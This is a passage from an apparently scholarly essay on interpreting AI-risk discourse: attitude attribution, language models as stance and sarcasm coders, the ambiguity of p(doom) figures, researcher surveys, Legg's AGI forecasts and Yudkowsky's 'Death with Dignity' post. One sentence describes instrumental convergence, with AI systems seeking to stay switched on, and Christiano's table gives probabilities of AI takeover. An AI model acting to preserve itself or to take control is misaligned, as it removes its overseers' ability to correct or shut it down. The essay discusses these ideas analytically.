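Some evidence suggested that readers fell back on their own opinions when the essay and the circumstances suggested different attitudes. In the debate experiment, readers' own attitudes correlated at 0.93 with those they attributed to an assigned defender of Castro, but this group had only seven readers. The correlation disappeared among the eight who had first written an assigned defence themselves, and the third experiment gave a less clear pattern. Still, a historian who thinks the danger from AI is real, or absurd, has reason to have someone of the other opinion read the doubtful posts.

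The basic result has held up well. Averages from more than 20 years of classes at Carleton College show that most students who read essays on school vouchers believed the writers really favoured the side the instructor had assigned to them. According to the college's *Possible Explanations*, researchers have found the same thing for over 30 years and on other topics.

Whether it is a mistake is less clear, because an assigned essay can be real evidence of what its writer thinks. Jones and Harris raised this objection themselves. A speech shows how familiar its author is with the arguments and how practised at making them, and people tend to know the arguments for their own side best. Jennings (2010), in *Determining the Internal Consistency of Attitude Attributions*, sets the point out as an equation. If A is the attitude, E the essay and C the circumstances in which the author wrote it,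 then

P(A | E, C) = P(A) × [P(C | A) ÷ P(C)] × [P(E | A, C) ÷ P(E | C)]

The first term on the right is how common the attitude was to begin with. The second is above 1 if people with that attitude were more likely than average to end up in those circumstances, for instance because the instructor gave students the side they preferred. The third is above 1 if, in those circumstances, they were more likely than average to write that essay. We learn nothing about the author from the essay only if the second and third terms both equal 1.

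Jennings then models what a writer under instructions would produce. Attitudes and essay positions both run from −4 (strongly against) to 4 (strongly for). A writer with attitude a who has to argue for position p aims at a(1 − s) + ps, where s is the strength of the pressure, from 0 for none to 1 for irresistible. If s is 0.5 and the assigned position is 2, an opponent with attitude −2 aims at 0, a lukewarm essay, while a supporter with attitude 2 aims at 2. If essays scatter around their targets with a standard deviation of one point, the supporter is about 7.4 times as likely as the opponent to produce an essay at 2. That ratio falls to about 1.6 when s is 0.75 and to exactly 1 when s is 1.

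With plausible settings the model reproduces the Castro ratings. It also closely matched the answers of 127 new students who rated assigned essays, but this was not a very demanding test because Jennings chose the value of s that gave the best match. On this account readers reason sensibly from assumptions about writers that appear to be wrong. Jennings cites earlier experiments in which readers judged the attitudes of real students who had written essays under instructions. The readers' estimates were closer to the positions in the essays than to the attitudes the students reported. Readers seem to underestimate how easily people can argue for something they don't believe.

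That matters on a forum like LessWrong, where regulars often reason from someone else's premise. If Dana wrote a fluent account of how everyone might die by 2040 in a thread that asked for one, her fluency is weak evidence that she expected it. It is even weaker evidence if she wrote just as fluently in the next thread, where the premise was that AI would go well. However, people choose which discussions to join, and someone who volunteers to explain MIRI's position probably has more sympathy with it than the average user, which makes the second term in the equation greater than 1. A historian can check this by looking at which premises Dana took up over the years, which the Duke students could not do with a single essay.

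The Duke students at least had the instruction on the page in front of them. Someone who sees Dana's comment as a screenshot won't know that the thread had set a premise. If they find out later, the experiments suggest they will correct for it only about half as much as they would by dismissing the comment altogether.

### Language models as readers

A historian with several hundred thousand messages to sort can now ask a language model to label each one as sincere or sarcastic, or as for or against a claim. The recent test closest to historical work is *LLM-Assisted Stance Detection in Scientific Discourse* (Kucuk, Kelestemur and Tanrikulu, 2026), which examined whether scientists who use Bayesian models of the mind regard them as descriptions of what the brain does or only as useful mathematics. This resembles asking whether a forum user believes a scenario or is just reasoning with it.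 Experts coded a set of passages, and the researchers refined their instructions to GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro until the labels reached a reliability of 0.76 on passages held back for testing, where 1 is perfect agreement. The three models then labelled 6,858 quotations from 210 articles. Their agreement on single quotations was 0.78, and when the researchers ranked whole articles by stance, the rankings correlated at 0.96 or higher. Labels for an author's whole output are thus likely to be more stable than the label on any one post.

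Models' scores on detecting sarcasm depend heavily on where the correct answers came from. *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Coders?* (2026) ranks models by how often they match reference labels for posts, some of which were chosen as hard cases of sarcasm. Gemini 2.0 Flash matched 99.2% of the labels and caught all of the hard sarcasm. It did much worse on a test that Kazemi, Fatemi and colleagues built from Reddit comments for *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* (2025). Reddit users often end a sarcastic comment with "/s", and the test uses that marker to determine the correct answers, so the answers come from the commenters themselves. A model has to classify three comments correctly to get one point, so guessing would score 12.5%. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 37.5%, equivalent to getting about 72% of individual comments right if its errors were independent. GPT-4o had the best score, 38.5%.

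These models date from early 2025 or before, and newer ones may well do better. No reader could score 100% on the Reddit comments, though, because plenty of people are sarcastic without typing the marker. People also have most reason to type it when they expect readers to miss the joke, so the marked comments may be unusually hard to judge. The posts that cause trouble for historians are hard in the same way, so I expect performance on a disputed comment to be nearer 72% than 99%.

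More reasoning did not help much in these tests. OpenAI's o3-mini was easily the best model overall on Kazemi and colleagues' benchmark, which is mostly logic, arithmetic and puzzles, but it scored only 24% on the sarcasm questions. Historians also can't assume that models from the same family perform equally well. In *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Coders?*, GPT-5 Mini detected 99% of the hard sarcasm, while GPT-5 Nano detected less than 5%.

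Researchers often say that a model labels texts as well as human annotators do. In *Beyond Polarization* (2026), four graduate students labelled 40 statements as opposing, neutral or supporting, and all four agreed on only 37.5% of them. The researchers then compared a model with each student in turn, checking which came closer to the consensus of the other three. The model did at least as well as the student in 94% of comparisons. This makes it a good substitute for one more outside reader, but the study did not compare its labels with the speakers' own views.

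Outside readers can agree with each other about whether a comment is sincere and all be wrong about what its author meant. Suppose 20 of a forum's 100 comments are jokes, and half of those jokes contain nothing that would tip off a stranger. Five careful annotators might each label the ten recognizable jokes correctly and take everything else as sincere. They would agree with each other on all 100 comments and with the commenters on 90, despite missing half the jokes. A sixth annotator, or a language model trained on the first five annotators' labels, would still miss the other ten jokes.

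*Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) compared the emotions readers saw in social media posts with those the posts' authors reported. The researchers had 123 people upload 729 of their own posts and tick the emotions each one expressed, from a list of 27 plus "neutral". Six human annotators and five language models then labelled the same posts. Their labels were scored with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when an annotator finds the author's emotions without adding others. The models averaged 0.40. Human annotators of the same age group, gender and race as the author averaged 0.32, and those who differed on at least two of these averaged 0.28. The models generally agreed with each other more than the humans did, but their labels were still not very close to the authors' own. Picking from 28 labels is much harder than deciding whether a comment is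 sarcastic, so the low scores can't be applied directly to irony. Annotators who resembled the author did better, which suggests that a former regular might read an old forum a little better than an outsider would, although the study tested only demographic resemblance.

Most data sets of political opinion include no answers from the people who wrote the posts. For *PolitiSky24* (2025), three experts read the posts of users on the social network Bluesky and decided what each user thought of two political targets. The researchers then gave models up to five posts from each user in favour of a target and five against, and had them infer the user's overall stance. A historian might copy that procedure because it gives the model contrary evidence instead of one striking post. *The Infrastructure Divide* (2026) let a model classify Reddit posts about data centres as taking no side, and the model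 put 57% of them in that category. A historian would be wise to include that option too, because a model that had to choose between "believes in AI doom" and "doesn't" would assign a belief to every idle remark in the archive.

Language models also have a weakness that the students in the earlier experiments did not, because their training text includes many of the old forum archives and the later quarrels about them. If a historian asks a model whether a famous post of Yudkowsky's was a joke, the model may repeat what critics or defenders decided years afterwards, and this would look like an independent reading. The historian can partly test for this by trying the model on obscure posts of the same kind, with the names removed.

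Obscure posts still need a source of correct labels. *Large Language Models for Subjective Language Understanding* (2025) describes one solution, a collection called iSarcasmEval whose makers asked people to identify the sarcasm in their own tweets and write out what they had literally meant. Many people who posted on SL4 and the early LessWrong are alive, so a historian could ask them to do the same for a sample of their old messages and measure how often human readers and models match their answers. But someone labelling their own comment from twenty years ago is also partly guessing, and may now prefer to see it as a joke.

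## What a casually stated probability shows

People on forums and podcasts often give a probability without anyone having said exactly what question they are answering. Such a figure can look easier to interpret than a joke because it has no tone to misread, and someone who writes "my p(doom) is 20%" was at least thinking about a probability.

### What p(doom) leaves out

The term "p(doom)" dates back to at least 2010, when LessWrong commenter Tim Tyler advised anyone interested in "p(DOOM)" not to ask an organisation that wanted their money to save the world. It became common after ChatGPT's release in late 2022, and its users have never agreed on a definition. According to *Stop talking about p(doom)*, a LessWrong post from January 2024, the podcaster Lex Fridman uses it for the chance that AI kills us at any point, while many other people use it for dangers such as nuclear war and climate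 change.

Even people who use "doom" only for outcomes caused by AI may mean the death of everyone, the death of most people, a takeover by AI systems that leaves people alive, or a future much worse than it could have been. Someone who takes "doom" to mean extinction could honestly give a p(doom) of about zero while thinking AI will probably kill nearly everyone but keep a few thousand people for study.

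The period a probability covers matters just as much. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is a steady 0.5% a year. Over ten years the chance is 1 − 0.995^10, or about 5%. Over 75 years it is 31%, and over an unlimited future it is 100%. Three people who agree on the annual risk could give these three answers because each has a different period in mind.

A bare number also doesn't show what it is conditional on. In August 2025 Yudkowsky asked people on X to stop trading p(doom)s. He complained that people with the same number may have wildly different models, and said the figure worth having is the probability of doom given some course of action. A LessWrong user copied the thread into *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"*. Suppose Alice thinks disaster is 90% likely if companies race to build superhuman AI and 5% likely if governments stop them, and she is 90% sure that governments will. Bob thinks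 disaster is only 15% likely if companies race, agrees on the 5%, and thinks there is a 15% chance that governments will stop them. Alice and Bob would both state a p(doom) of 13.5%.

Alice: 0.10 × 0.90 + 0.90 × 0.05 = 0.135

Bob: 0.85 × 0.15 + 0.15 × 0.05 = 0.135

Alice and Bob would both say their p(doom) is 13.5%, so a historian who sorted AI risk thinkers by p(doom) would group them together. But they are likely to disagree about most of the policies people argue over, because Alice thinks a race would be a catastrophe and Bob thinks it would probably be fine.

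A casually stated probability may express what forecasters call an "inside view", which is what a person's own model of the problem implies, or an "all things considered" view, which also gives weight to other people's opinions and to the chance that the model is wrong. A blogger who wrote *My P(doom) is 2.76%. Here's why* admitted to having got an earlier figure "mostly through vibes", and replaced it by putting probabilities on eleven claims, such as that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people in every area, isn't coming soon. About a year later, in *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's why*, the same blogger reported an inside view of 42.22% and an all-things-considered figure of 17.42%. The blogger said that new evidence had raised the number modestly and that most of the increase came from no longer marking down the inside view so heavily, which a reader couldn't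 learn from the two titles alone.

Mixing the two kinds of figure can distort an average. Suppose Dana's own model gives 80%, and those of two colleagues give 10% each. The average of the three models is 33%. If one colleague splits the difference after talking to Dana, that colleague will say 45%, and the average of the three stated figures will be (80 + 45 + 10) ÷ 3 = 45%. The average rises even though nobody has learned anything new about AI, because it counts part of Dana's opinion twice.

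### Christiano's several answers

Paul Christiano tried to clear up these ambiguities in a 2023 LessWrong post, "My views on 'doom'", after he had quoted some numbers on a podcast and seen people misinterpret them. He answered several versions of the question at once. *Graphical representations of Paul Christiano's doom model*, an EA Forum post, reproduces his breakdown:

| Outcome | Probability | Components |
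|---|---|---|
| AI takeover | 22% | 15% from AI systems that humans build; 7% from smarter systems that those systems build later |
| Most humans die within ten years of powerful AI | 20% | 11% because of a takeover; 9% for other reasons, such as more destructive wars |
| Humanity has irreversibly messed up its future within ten years of powerful AI | 46% | 22% takeover; 9% extinction without a takeover; 15% other ways, such as a permanent dystopia |

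By "powerful AI" Christiano meant AI good enough to make human labour obsolete. The rows overlap, so we can't add them together. A newspaper could truthfully report his p(doom) as 11%, 20%, 22% or 46%, depending on which outcome it meant. The 11% is for AI taking over and most people dying. Having several figures confused people who knew his work well. One reader, who put the chance of an irreversibly ruined future at 80–90%, said the two of them were closer than he had thought, because he had taken Christiano's number to be nearer 20% than 50%.

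Some of the definitions are still unclear. Christiano wrote "most humans die" in one place and treated the 9% as a probability of extinction in another. When a reader asked about this, he said he had been imprecise. A commenter on the EA Forum post objected that a future can be neither good nor irreversibly ruined. It is hard to say which row would include a future in which an immortal dictator ruled for a thousand years and things then went well.

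Christiano's figures already allow for the efforts he expected people to make to prevent disaster. In the comments, he said that if nobody made any effort to avoid a takeover, he thought the chance that AI systems built by humans would take over was more like 50%, compared with the 15% in the table. If that neglect went on indefinitely, it might be 80–90%. He added that it matters a great deal what "no effort" means and that he wasn't sure the idea was fully coherent. A critic would be wrong to quote the 50% as his forecast, because he expected people to make some effort.

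Christiano was unusually frank about how imprecise his numbers were. He told readers to treat them as having "0.5 significant figures", and said that on different days he might answer the same question with 33%, 50% or 66%, usually without having learned anything in between. A takeover estimate of 30% from him a month later would therefore have been poor evidence that he had changed his mind. He wrote that only the 15% had much to do with his job, and he didn't recommend that anyone defer even to that.

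A careful statement of this kind is much better evidence than a number given offhand on a podcast, mostly because it makes clear what the number refers to. The number itself may be no more exact. We can be fairly confident that in 2023 Christiano thought an AI takeover was a serious danger but less likely than not. We can also be fairly confident that he thought there were many ways to ruin the future without one, which we couldn't have learned from "22%" alone.

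### Words, percentages and odds

Many older posts contain no number, only a "probably" or a "real chance". Sherman Kent's *Words of Estimative Probability* gives the classic warning about such phrases. In March 1951, he and his colleagues in American intelligence issued an estimate stating that an attack on Yugoslavia that year "should be considered a serious possibility". A few days later, a State Department official asked him what odds they had in mind. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. The official was jolted, because he and his staff had taken the phrase to mean something much less likely. Kent then asked the other members of the board that had approved the wording, and their answers ranged from 20–80 to 80–20.

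These people had gone over the text together but didn't discover their disagreement until somebody asked for a number. People in a forum thread who all agree that AI catastrophe is "a real possibility" may disagree just as much about how likely it is.

Kent's remedy was a table that tied a few phrases to ranges. "Almost certain" stood for about 93%, give or take 6 points, and "probable" for about 75%, give or take 12. He later accepted "we believe" as a synonym for "probable", so in an estimate that followed his rules it would mean 63% to 87%. He wanted analysts to keep the plain word "possible" for things whose odds they couldn't estimate, which is close to the phrase Benito was looking for on LessWrong. Many of Kent's colleagues ignored the scheme or laughed at it. We can't use his table to work out what a blogger means by "probably", since the blogger never agreed to use it. A survey that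 David Wark reported in *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions* helps somewhat, because it found general agreement about "probable" and a few equivalents, though much disagreement about other expressions.

Among stated probabilities, 50% is the most suspect. The psychologists Baruch Fischhoff and Wändi Bruine de Bruin argued in the late 1990s that when people can write down any probability, too many write 50 because they use "fifty-fifty" to mean that they have no idea. These answers can greatly distort an average. If 70 people out of 100 put a risk at 5% and the other 30 write 50% because they don't know, the median is 5% but the mean is 18.5%, although nobody in the group thinks the risk is anywhere near 18.5%. A lone "50%" in a comment is ambiguous in the same way, and the surrounding sentences usually matter more than the figure. The writer may mean it as a probability if they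 have just compared the arguments on each side, but probably doesn't if they add "who knows".

Small probabilities are even less stable. The Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which experts and superforecasters (people with a strong record in forecasting contests) estimated the risk of human extinction by 2100. It also surveyed 912 college graduates, whose median estimate was 5%, compared with 1% for the superforecasters and 6% for the experts. For extinction caused by AI, the medians were 2%, 0.38% and 3% respectively. The institute then gave people from the same sample of graduates examples of low probabilities and asked them for odds instead. Their median for extinction from any cause fell to 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times lower than 5%. A reader commenting under *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* called this one of the most interesting results in the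 report.

The new version changed two things at once, so we can't tell how much of the drop came from the odds format and how much from the examples. Either way, many of these people can't have had a settled credence that both questions measured. When people have to answer in whole percentages, 1% feels like the smallest serious answer, and they can easily write 5% for something they hardly believe in. The respondents were members of the public, and the answers of AI researchers who have thought about the subject for years would presumably change less. But a historian should be cautious about drawing conclusions from a casual "2%" from someone who has never said how it compares with, say, the risk of dying in a car crash.

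### Surveys of researchers

Survey researchers at least write their questions down, so we can see how much the wording matters. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Katja Grace and colleagues at AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, surveyed people who publish at AI conferences and gave each participant one of three questions. One asked for the probability that future AI advances cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Another asked for the probability that this happens because humans can't control advanced AI systems. The third repeated the first question with a limit of 100 years.

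The second and third outcomes are special cases of the first, so it is inconsistent to give either of them a higher probability than the first. Yet in the group's 2022 survey, the median answer was 5% for AI causing the outcome in any way and 10% for AI causing it through a failure of control. Different people answered the two questions, so no one contradicted themselves. People also prefer round numbers, so few answers fall between 5% and 10%, and a handful of respondents can move the median from one to the other. Naming a cause may also have made the outcome easier to imagine and therefore seem more likely. A difference between 5% and 10% in a survey like this one is therefore weak evidence of anything, as is the same difference between two AI risk thinkers who answered different questions.

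All three wordings cover "disempowerment" as well as extinction, so a headline about AI researchers seeing a 5% chance of human extinction leaves out part of what the 5% covers.

Critics also suspect that worried researchers are more likely to take part. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reported complaints from AI researchers about the framing of the questions and about funding linked to effective altruism. AI Impacts' *FAQ* addresses the possibility that less worried people started the survey but didn't finish it. Of the people who answered at least one question in 2023, 95% reached the last page, and the medians for the extinction questions would still be 5% even if all the dropouts had been the least concerned respondents. This doesn't account for people who never opened the survey.

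In May 2021 Rob Bensinger, who works at MIRI, sent two questions to about 117 people working on long-term AI risk. *"Existential risk from AI" survey results* reports the 44 replies he got. Both questions asked how likely they thought it was that the overall value of the future would be "drastically less than it could have been", the first because humanity doesn't do enough technical safety research, and the second because AI systems don't do what the people deploying them intended. The median answers were 20% for the first question and 30% for the second, and the means were about 30% and 40%.

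Reporting these figures as AI safety researchers' probability of doom would leave out a lot. The questions don't mention death. One respondent who answered 20% to both pointed out that the wording could describe either a wonderful future that might have been better still or the destruction of the world, and had tried to "split the difference". Another answered 50% to the second question but added that the most plausible narrow reading would make it about 15%. A third would have dropped from 56% to 38% if the phrase about what deployers intended were taken literally. Even someone who answered 98% and 96% said the second might be 85%, depending on whether a disaster counts as "unintended" when the people responsible didn't care. These specialists' numbers varied with how they read one question on one day, without any new information about AI. For the respondent who answered 50%, the choice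 of reading made a bigger difference than most public disagreements about p(doom).

The low response rate means that selection may also have skewed the results. At least half of those who replied gave 20% or more to the first question. If everyone who ignored the survey would have given less, the share among all 117 people surveyed could be as low as about a fifth. Bensinger had guessed in 2017 that at least 80% of safety researchers at five leading organisations would put more than 10% on a similar claim. Of the 19 respondents who fitted that description, 11 gave more than 10%.

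A second survey from the same period shows how unstable such results are. For *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, Clarke, Carlier and Schuett (2021) invited 135 safety and governance researchers in August 2020, at many of the same organisations, and 75 replied. They asked about existential catastrophe due to AI without restricting the cause as Bensinger had, which should have produced higher numbers than his, but their median was 10% and their mean 23%. The two surveys defined the catastrophe a little differently and reached different people, and nobody has worked out which difference mattered more.

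A historian has no general justification for adjusting publicly stated probabilities upward on the theory that everyone was secretly more worried. A commenter on the EA Forum copy of *Existential risk from AI survey results* considered whether people give lower numbers under their own names than in anonymous surveys, for fear of looking like cranks, and found that the record didn't support this. Three earlier anonymous surveys had produced notably lower estimates than Bensinger's.

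More recent work looks at the reasons for the number rather than its size. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts and found that they fell into two groups, those who see AI as a tool people can control and those who see it as an agent people can't. Only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, the argument that AI systems with very different goals would seek many of the same means, such as staying switched on. The least worried experts tended to be the least familiar with such ideas. An eminent researcher who gives a low figure might therefore have studied the arguments and found them weak, or might never have encountered them, and these are different beliefs to attribute to a person.

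### Legg's forecasts

Shane Legg, who co-founded the AI company DeepMind, has publicly forecast the arrival of AGI for so long that we can compare his loose statements with his careful ones. In December 2009 he posted his annual predictions on his personal blog under the title *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING*. The tone is chatty. He gloats at people who had doubted that computers would keep getting faster ("Ha ha, told you so") and calls the projected speeds "just plain nuts". But his AGI forecast is more careful than the tone suggests. Legg wrote that for ten years he had predicted roughly human-level AGI in 2025. When he tried to quantify his beliefs more systematically, he found that 2025 was still the single most likely year, but the average of his distribution was 2028, with a 90% range of 2018 to 2036.

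Legg's 90% range is much more informative than a p(doom), and he defended it in the comments. Carl Shulman objected that anyone 90% sure of such a narrow window needed to explain why other well-informed people disagreed. Legg answered that the few people he knew who followed both neuroscience and AI had roughly similar estimates, and conceded that there was "quite likely a selection bias" in whom he had asked. So we can tell that the range came mainly from his own model of the field, with little allowance for the many experts outside that small circle.

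In 2011 a LessWrong user interviewed Legg by e-mail, using carefully defined questions. Asked when there would be a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of human-level machine intelligence, assuming no global catastrophe halted progress, Legg answered 2018, 2028 and 2050. On the last day of that year he wrote on his blog that his forecast was unchanged, and described it as a log-normal distribution (a bell curve stretched towards later dates) with a mean of 2028 and a mode, or most likely year, of 2025. The two statements don't quite match. If we start such a distribution in 2010, its midpoint is about 2027, but it leaves less than a 1% chance of AGI arriving after 2050, compared with the 10% he gave in the interview. He seems to have estimated the tail afresh each time, though the middle of his forecast was stable.

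In the same interview, Legg gave a much looser answer when asked for the probability of human extinction as a result of badly made AI. He said that it depended on the definitions, and that for extinction within about a year of human-level AI he didn't know: "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%." Recording this in a table as a range of 5–50% would treat it as an estimate, though he had declined to give one. The table would probably also leave out the condition that the AI was badly made. This loose answer came from a formal questionnaire, while the careful figure came from a boastful blog post, so tone and setting are a poor guide to how much work went into a number.

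Later retellings have simplified the story a little. TIME reports the 2011 estimate of a 50% chance by 2028, and adds that Legg says he made this prediction more than two decades ago. But according to the 2009 post, which is closer to the event, his prediction for the previous ten years had been 2025, and 2028 was a new refinement. The three-year difference is small for a forecast of this length, but it would matter more to someone writing about when a particular belief was formed.

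His recent figures concern a different event. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"* reports that Legg gave a 50% chance by 2028 to minimal AGI, which he defines as an artificial agent that can handle the cognitive tasks most people typically perform. He expected full AGI, which would also cover tasks such as devising new scientific theories, three to six years later. In November 2026, as Digg reported, he put minimal AGI before 2028 at over 50%, with a provisional estimate of 65%. The 65% isn't directly comparable with his 50% from 2011, because "human-level machine intelligence" was defined differently then, and he complained in that interview that "human level" was a vague term. It is fairer to compare it with his earlier 50% for minimal AGI. However, "by 2028" might include the year 2028 and "before 2028" doesn't, in which case his confidence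 rose by more than the two percentages suggest.

Field's survey defined AGI as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. Legg could expect minimal AGI within thirteen months and still think AGI by the survey's definition was years away.

### Flat assertions

In September 2025, Yudkowsky and his MIRI colleague Nate Soares published a book whose title is an unqualified prediction, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. A critic, in *Against If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies*, took them to believe that if people build superhuman AI it is "approximately a guarantee that everyone dies", and that this is about as obvious as that a computer would beat a human at chess. The critic sided with the philosopher Will MacAskill, who puts the odds of misaligned AI killing or disempowering everyone at 2.6%.

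The title *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is not enough on its own to show near-certainty. "Smoking kills" is a fair warning even though many smokers die of something else, and adding a probability to the book's title would have hurt sales. The likelihood ratios from earlier give a rough estimate of how strongly a flat assertion indicates near-certainty. Suppose people who put a claim at 60%, 90% and 99% are equally common, and that 20%, 50% and 80% of them respectively would state it without any qualification. Someone who does so then has a 53% chance of being in the 99% group, a 33% chance of being in the 90% group and a 13% chance of being in the 60% group. The assertion is therefore some evidence of near-certainty, but there is still nearly an even chance that the person is less confident than that.

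The critic also relied on the book's argument and on its remedy, which he summed up as "ban or bust". Both make more sense if the credence is very high. A reporter for The New York Times opened *A.I.'s Prophet of Doom Wants to Shut It All Down* (2025) by recalling that when they first met, Yudkowsky said there was a 99.5% chance that AI was going to kill him. Yet a month before the book came out, in the thread against p(doom), Yudkowsky had written that such numbers are pretty rough and that he doesn't force his own mind to think in those terms. These statements are compatible if 99.5% was a vivid way of saying "almost certainly", but they make it unwise to treat the figure as exact. The chance of survival is ten times higher at 95% than at 99.5%, and a remark to a journalist, remembered later, can't support that much precision. With the "0%" in Yudkowsky's April Fools' Day post, "Death with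 Dignity", readers also have to judge whether he was joking.

The title is also a conditional, like Dana's paperclips comment, while MacAskill's 2.6% is an overall risk. The two sides probably still disagree, although many disagreements between people with different p(doom)s disappear once their estimates are put in the same terms. If everyone's death were 95% likely once somebody built superhuman AI, an overall risk of 2.6% would require the chance of anybody building it to be below 3%. MacAskill can't be assuming a chance that low, because he writes about managing an explosion in AI capabilities as a real prospect.

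Some people decline to give a number. When an interviewer asked the AI safety researcher Neel Nanda for his p(doom), he refused, saying that he wasn't particularly confident in his answer and that asking for off-the-cuff figures "falsely implies that they matter more than they do". His refusal is evidence of what he thinks of the question. It doesn't show that he was being evasive or thought the risk was small, so a reader needs other evidence to judge his credence.

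### What to record beside a number

A historian who quotes a probability should copy down the question along with the answer, in its original words, and note who asked it and where. If there was no question, that is worth noting too, since a figure someone volunteers in the middle of an argument may be there to win it. Here is how a few of the numbers above look with the most important details attached:

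| Figure | Event | Deadline | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legg, 2011: 50% | Human-level machine intelligence | By 2028 | No global catastrophe halts progress |
| Christiano, 2023: 46% | Humanity has irreversibly messed up its future | Ten years after powerful AI | None, but allows for expected efforts at prevention |
| MacAskill, 2025: 2.6% | Misaligned AI kills or disempowers everyone | Not given | Not given |
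| Yudkowsky, recalled by a reporter in 2025: 99.5% | AI kills the reporter | Not given | Not given |

The record should also include anything the author said about precision, and whether the number was an inside view or took other people's opinions into account. Each of Christiano's percentages should appear with his remark about half a significant figure. Other figures the same person gave at about the same time are useful because they show how much the number varies when nothing has happened to change it. The entry for Yudkowsky's 99.5% should note that the figure comes from a reporter's memory of a conversation, with no transcript. The record should also mention any money the author bet on the claim.

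If an author gives a probability of "doom" without defining the word or stating a period, the record should leave both unspecified. A historian who fills in "extinction" and "this century", however natural those assumptions are, is no longer reporting what the author believed. If the author later explains the number, the explanation should be recorded as a separate entry with its own date.

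## Jokes and provocations: three close readings

Readers have to decide how much of Yudkowsky's April Fools' Day post was a joke before they can interpret its "0%". A similar problem arises with Sam Altman's 2015 remark that AI would probably end the world and with a message about race and intelligence that Nick Bostrom sent to the Extropians list in 1996. Yudkowsky's post is the best documented of the three, because readers argued about it in more than 500 comments and a colleague then explained, with Yudkowsky's approval, which parts he had meant.

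### "Death with Dignity"

Yudkowsky published "MIRI announces new 'Death With Dignity' strategy" on LessWrong on 1 April 2022. He began by saying it was obvious that humanity would not solve the alignment problem, or even try very hard. He suggested that, since survival was out of reach, people working on the problem should aim to help humanity die with slightly more dignity.

Most of the post is a set of imaginary questions and answers in which he ruled out the resignation this seems to express. Asked whether dying with dignity meant accepting death and giving up a hopeless fight, he answered "Don't be ridiculous", because giving up wouldn't improve anyone's chances. He also told readers not to break their ethical rules, not to lie to keep other people calm, and not to stake everything on an unlikely scheme just because everyone would die without it. People who reason that way, he argued,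 rarely stop at one comforting assumption. Somebody who assumes away three unwelcome facts, each independently 80% likely to be true, is planning for a world with a probability of 0.2³, or 0.8%.

Yudkowsky even measured dignity in bits, one for each doubling of the odds of survival. Going from 0.1% to 0.2% adds almost exactly one bit, as does going from 10% to about 18%. His example was a project that doubles humanity's chance of survival "from 0% to 0%".

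This definition is good evidence that the 0% was a small number rounded down. If Yudkowsky had meant exactly zero, doubling it would achieve nothing and nobody could earn any dignity. Elsewhere in the post, he also imagined a scheme whose chance of success looked "more like 0.1% than 0". It is less clear how small a number he meant. Rob Bensinger, his colleague at MIRI, said in the comments that he wouldn't believe Yudkowsky if he put the chance at one in a billion. One in 100,000 was much lower than Bensinger's own figure, but it didn't strike him as a misunderstanding. Getting from one in a thousand to an even chance takes about ten bits of dignity, and getting there from one in a billion takes about thirty, so two people could both say "0%" and disagree greatly about how hard the problem is.

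### The answer about April Fools' Day

Towards the end, the imaginary questioner worries that fools might do something desperate if people speak this plainly. Yudkowsky answers that people should speak plainly anyway, but should leave those who might panic "an easy line of retreat". The questioner then asks whether the post is an April Fools' joke. "Why, of course!" he replies, adding that it is a preview of what he might have to say later if matters got that desperate. The questioner is relieved. Yudkowsky tells them that only they can decide which mental world to live in. When they ask how, he says to work out what is true and let nothing else affect the decision.

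The answer gave readers the line of retreat he had just promised. Anyone who wanted the post to be a joke could stop reading at "Why, of course!", while anyone who read on would find him saying that wanting it to be a joke was a bad reason to believe it was one. Yudkowsky was labelling a serious essay as a joke, the reverse of Skinner's example of irony, in which Defoe disguised mockery as a serious proposal.

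Not everyone saw this. One reader said the post had brought them to tears, another said they were going drinking, and several said it had persuaded them to start working on alignment. A newcomer asked why everybody on the site agreed that AI would inevitably destroy the planet, and regulars explained that they didn't. Another reader took a long time to decide whether the post gave Yudkowsky's current thoughts or, as the word "preview" suggests, thoughts he expected to have in a worse future. A critic who strongly downvoted the post suspected that the date was meant to give Yudkowsky plausible deniability for extreme claims he had hardly supported.

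The reply post *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* took Yudkowsky to be sincere. (In card games, "outs" are the cards that could still win you the hand.) It attributed three claims to him: that humanity is very likely doomed, that the right response is to maximise the log odds of survival, and that the way to do so is to adopt the "dying with dignity" mindset. It accepted the first two for the sake of argument and objected to the mindset as demotivating and depressing. Its summary left out the literal 0% and the supposed announcement by MIRI, and turned out to be close to what Yudkowsky had meant.

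The date did little to help readers tell whether a post was a joke, because people also publish serious posts on 1 April. When a serious post about the finances of AI companies appeared on the EA Forum that day, a reader suggested adding a disclaimer.

One reader said they would count the April Fools answer as a lie if Yudkowsky really thought the situation was this desperate. He replied that a lie has to be an attempt to deceive, and that saying "I'm a teapot" is no lie when everyone knows you aren't one. The reader asked what everyone was supposed to know in this case. Marsili explains in *Lying and Insincerity* that philosophers typically define a lie as an explicit assertion of something the speaker believes to be false. They dispute whether it also requires an intent to deceive and assertoric force, which roughly means that the speaker is vouching for the claim. Yudkowsky's defence relies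 on those further conditions. But the teapot comparison is poor, because many readers did not know whether he was joking, and he had said that he wanted to leave some of them a way out. Whether or not the answer was a lie, an author's own statement that a text is a joke can be less reliable than the rest of the text.

His other replies were more informative. One commenter objected that the log-odds measure leads to inconsistent choices. Suppose we must choose between a guaranteed 0.5% chance of survival and a coin toss between 0.1% and 1%. The coin toss gives a better overall chance, 0.55%, but its average log odds only match those of a guaranteed 0.32% chance, so someone who maximised dignity would turn it down. Yudkowsky answered seriously and at some length that dignity was a guide for short-term decisions, like a gambler's habit of staking only a fraction of the bankroll, and that in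 the long run people should still maximise the plain probability of survival. Such a careful defence suggests that he didn't intend the measure only as a joke. He told a sympathetic reader that he couldn't see how to win even if he were given one restart.

### Bensinger's explanation

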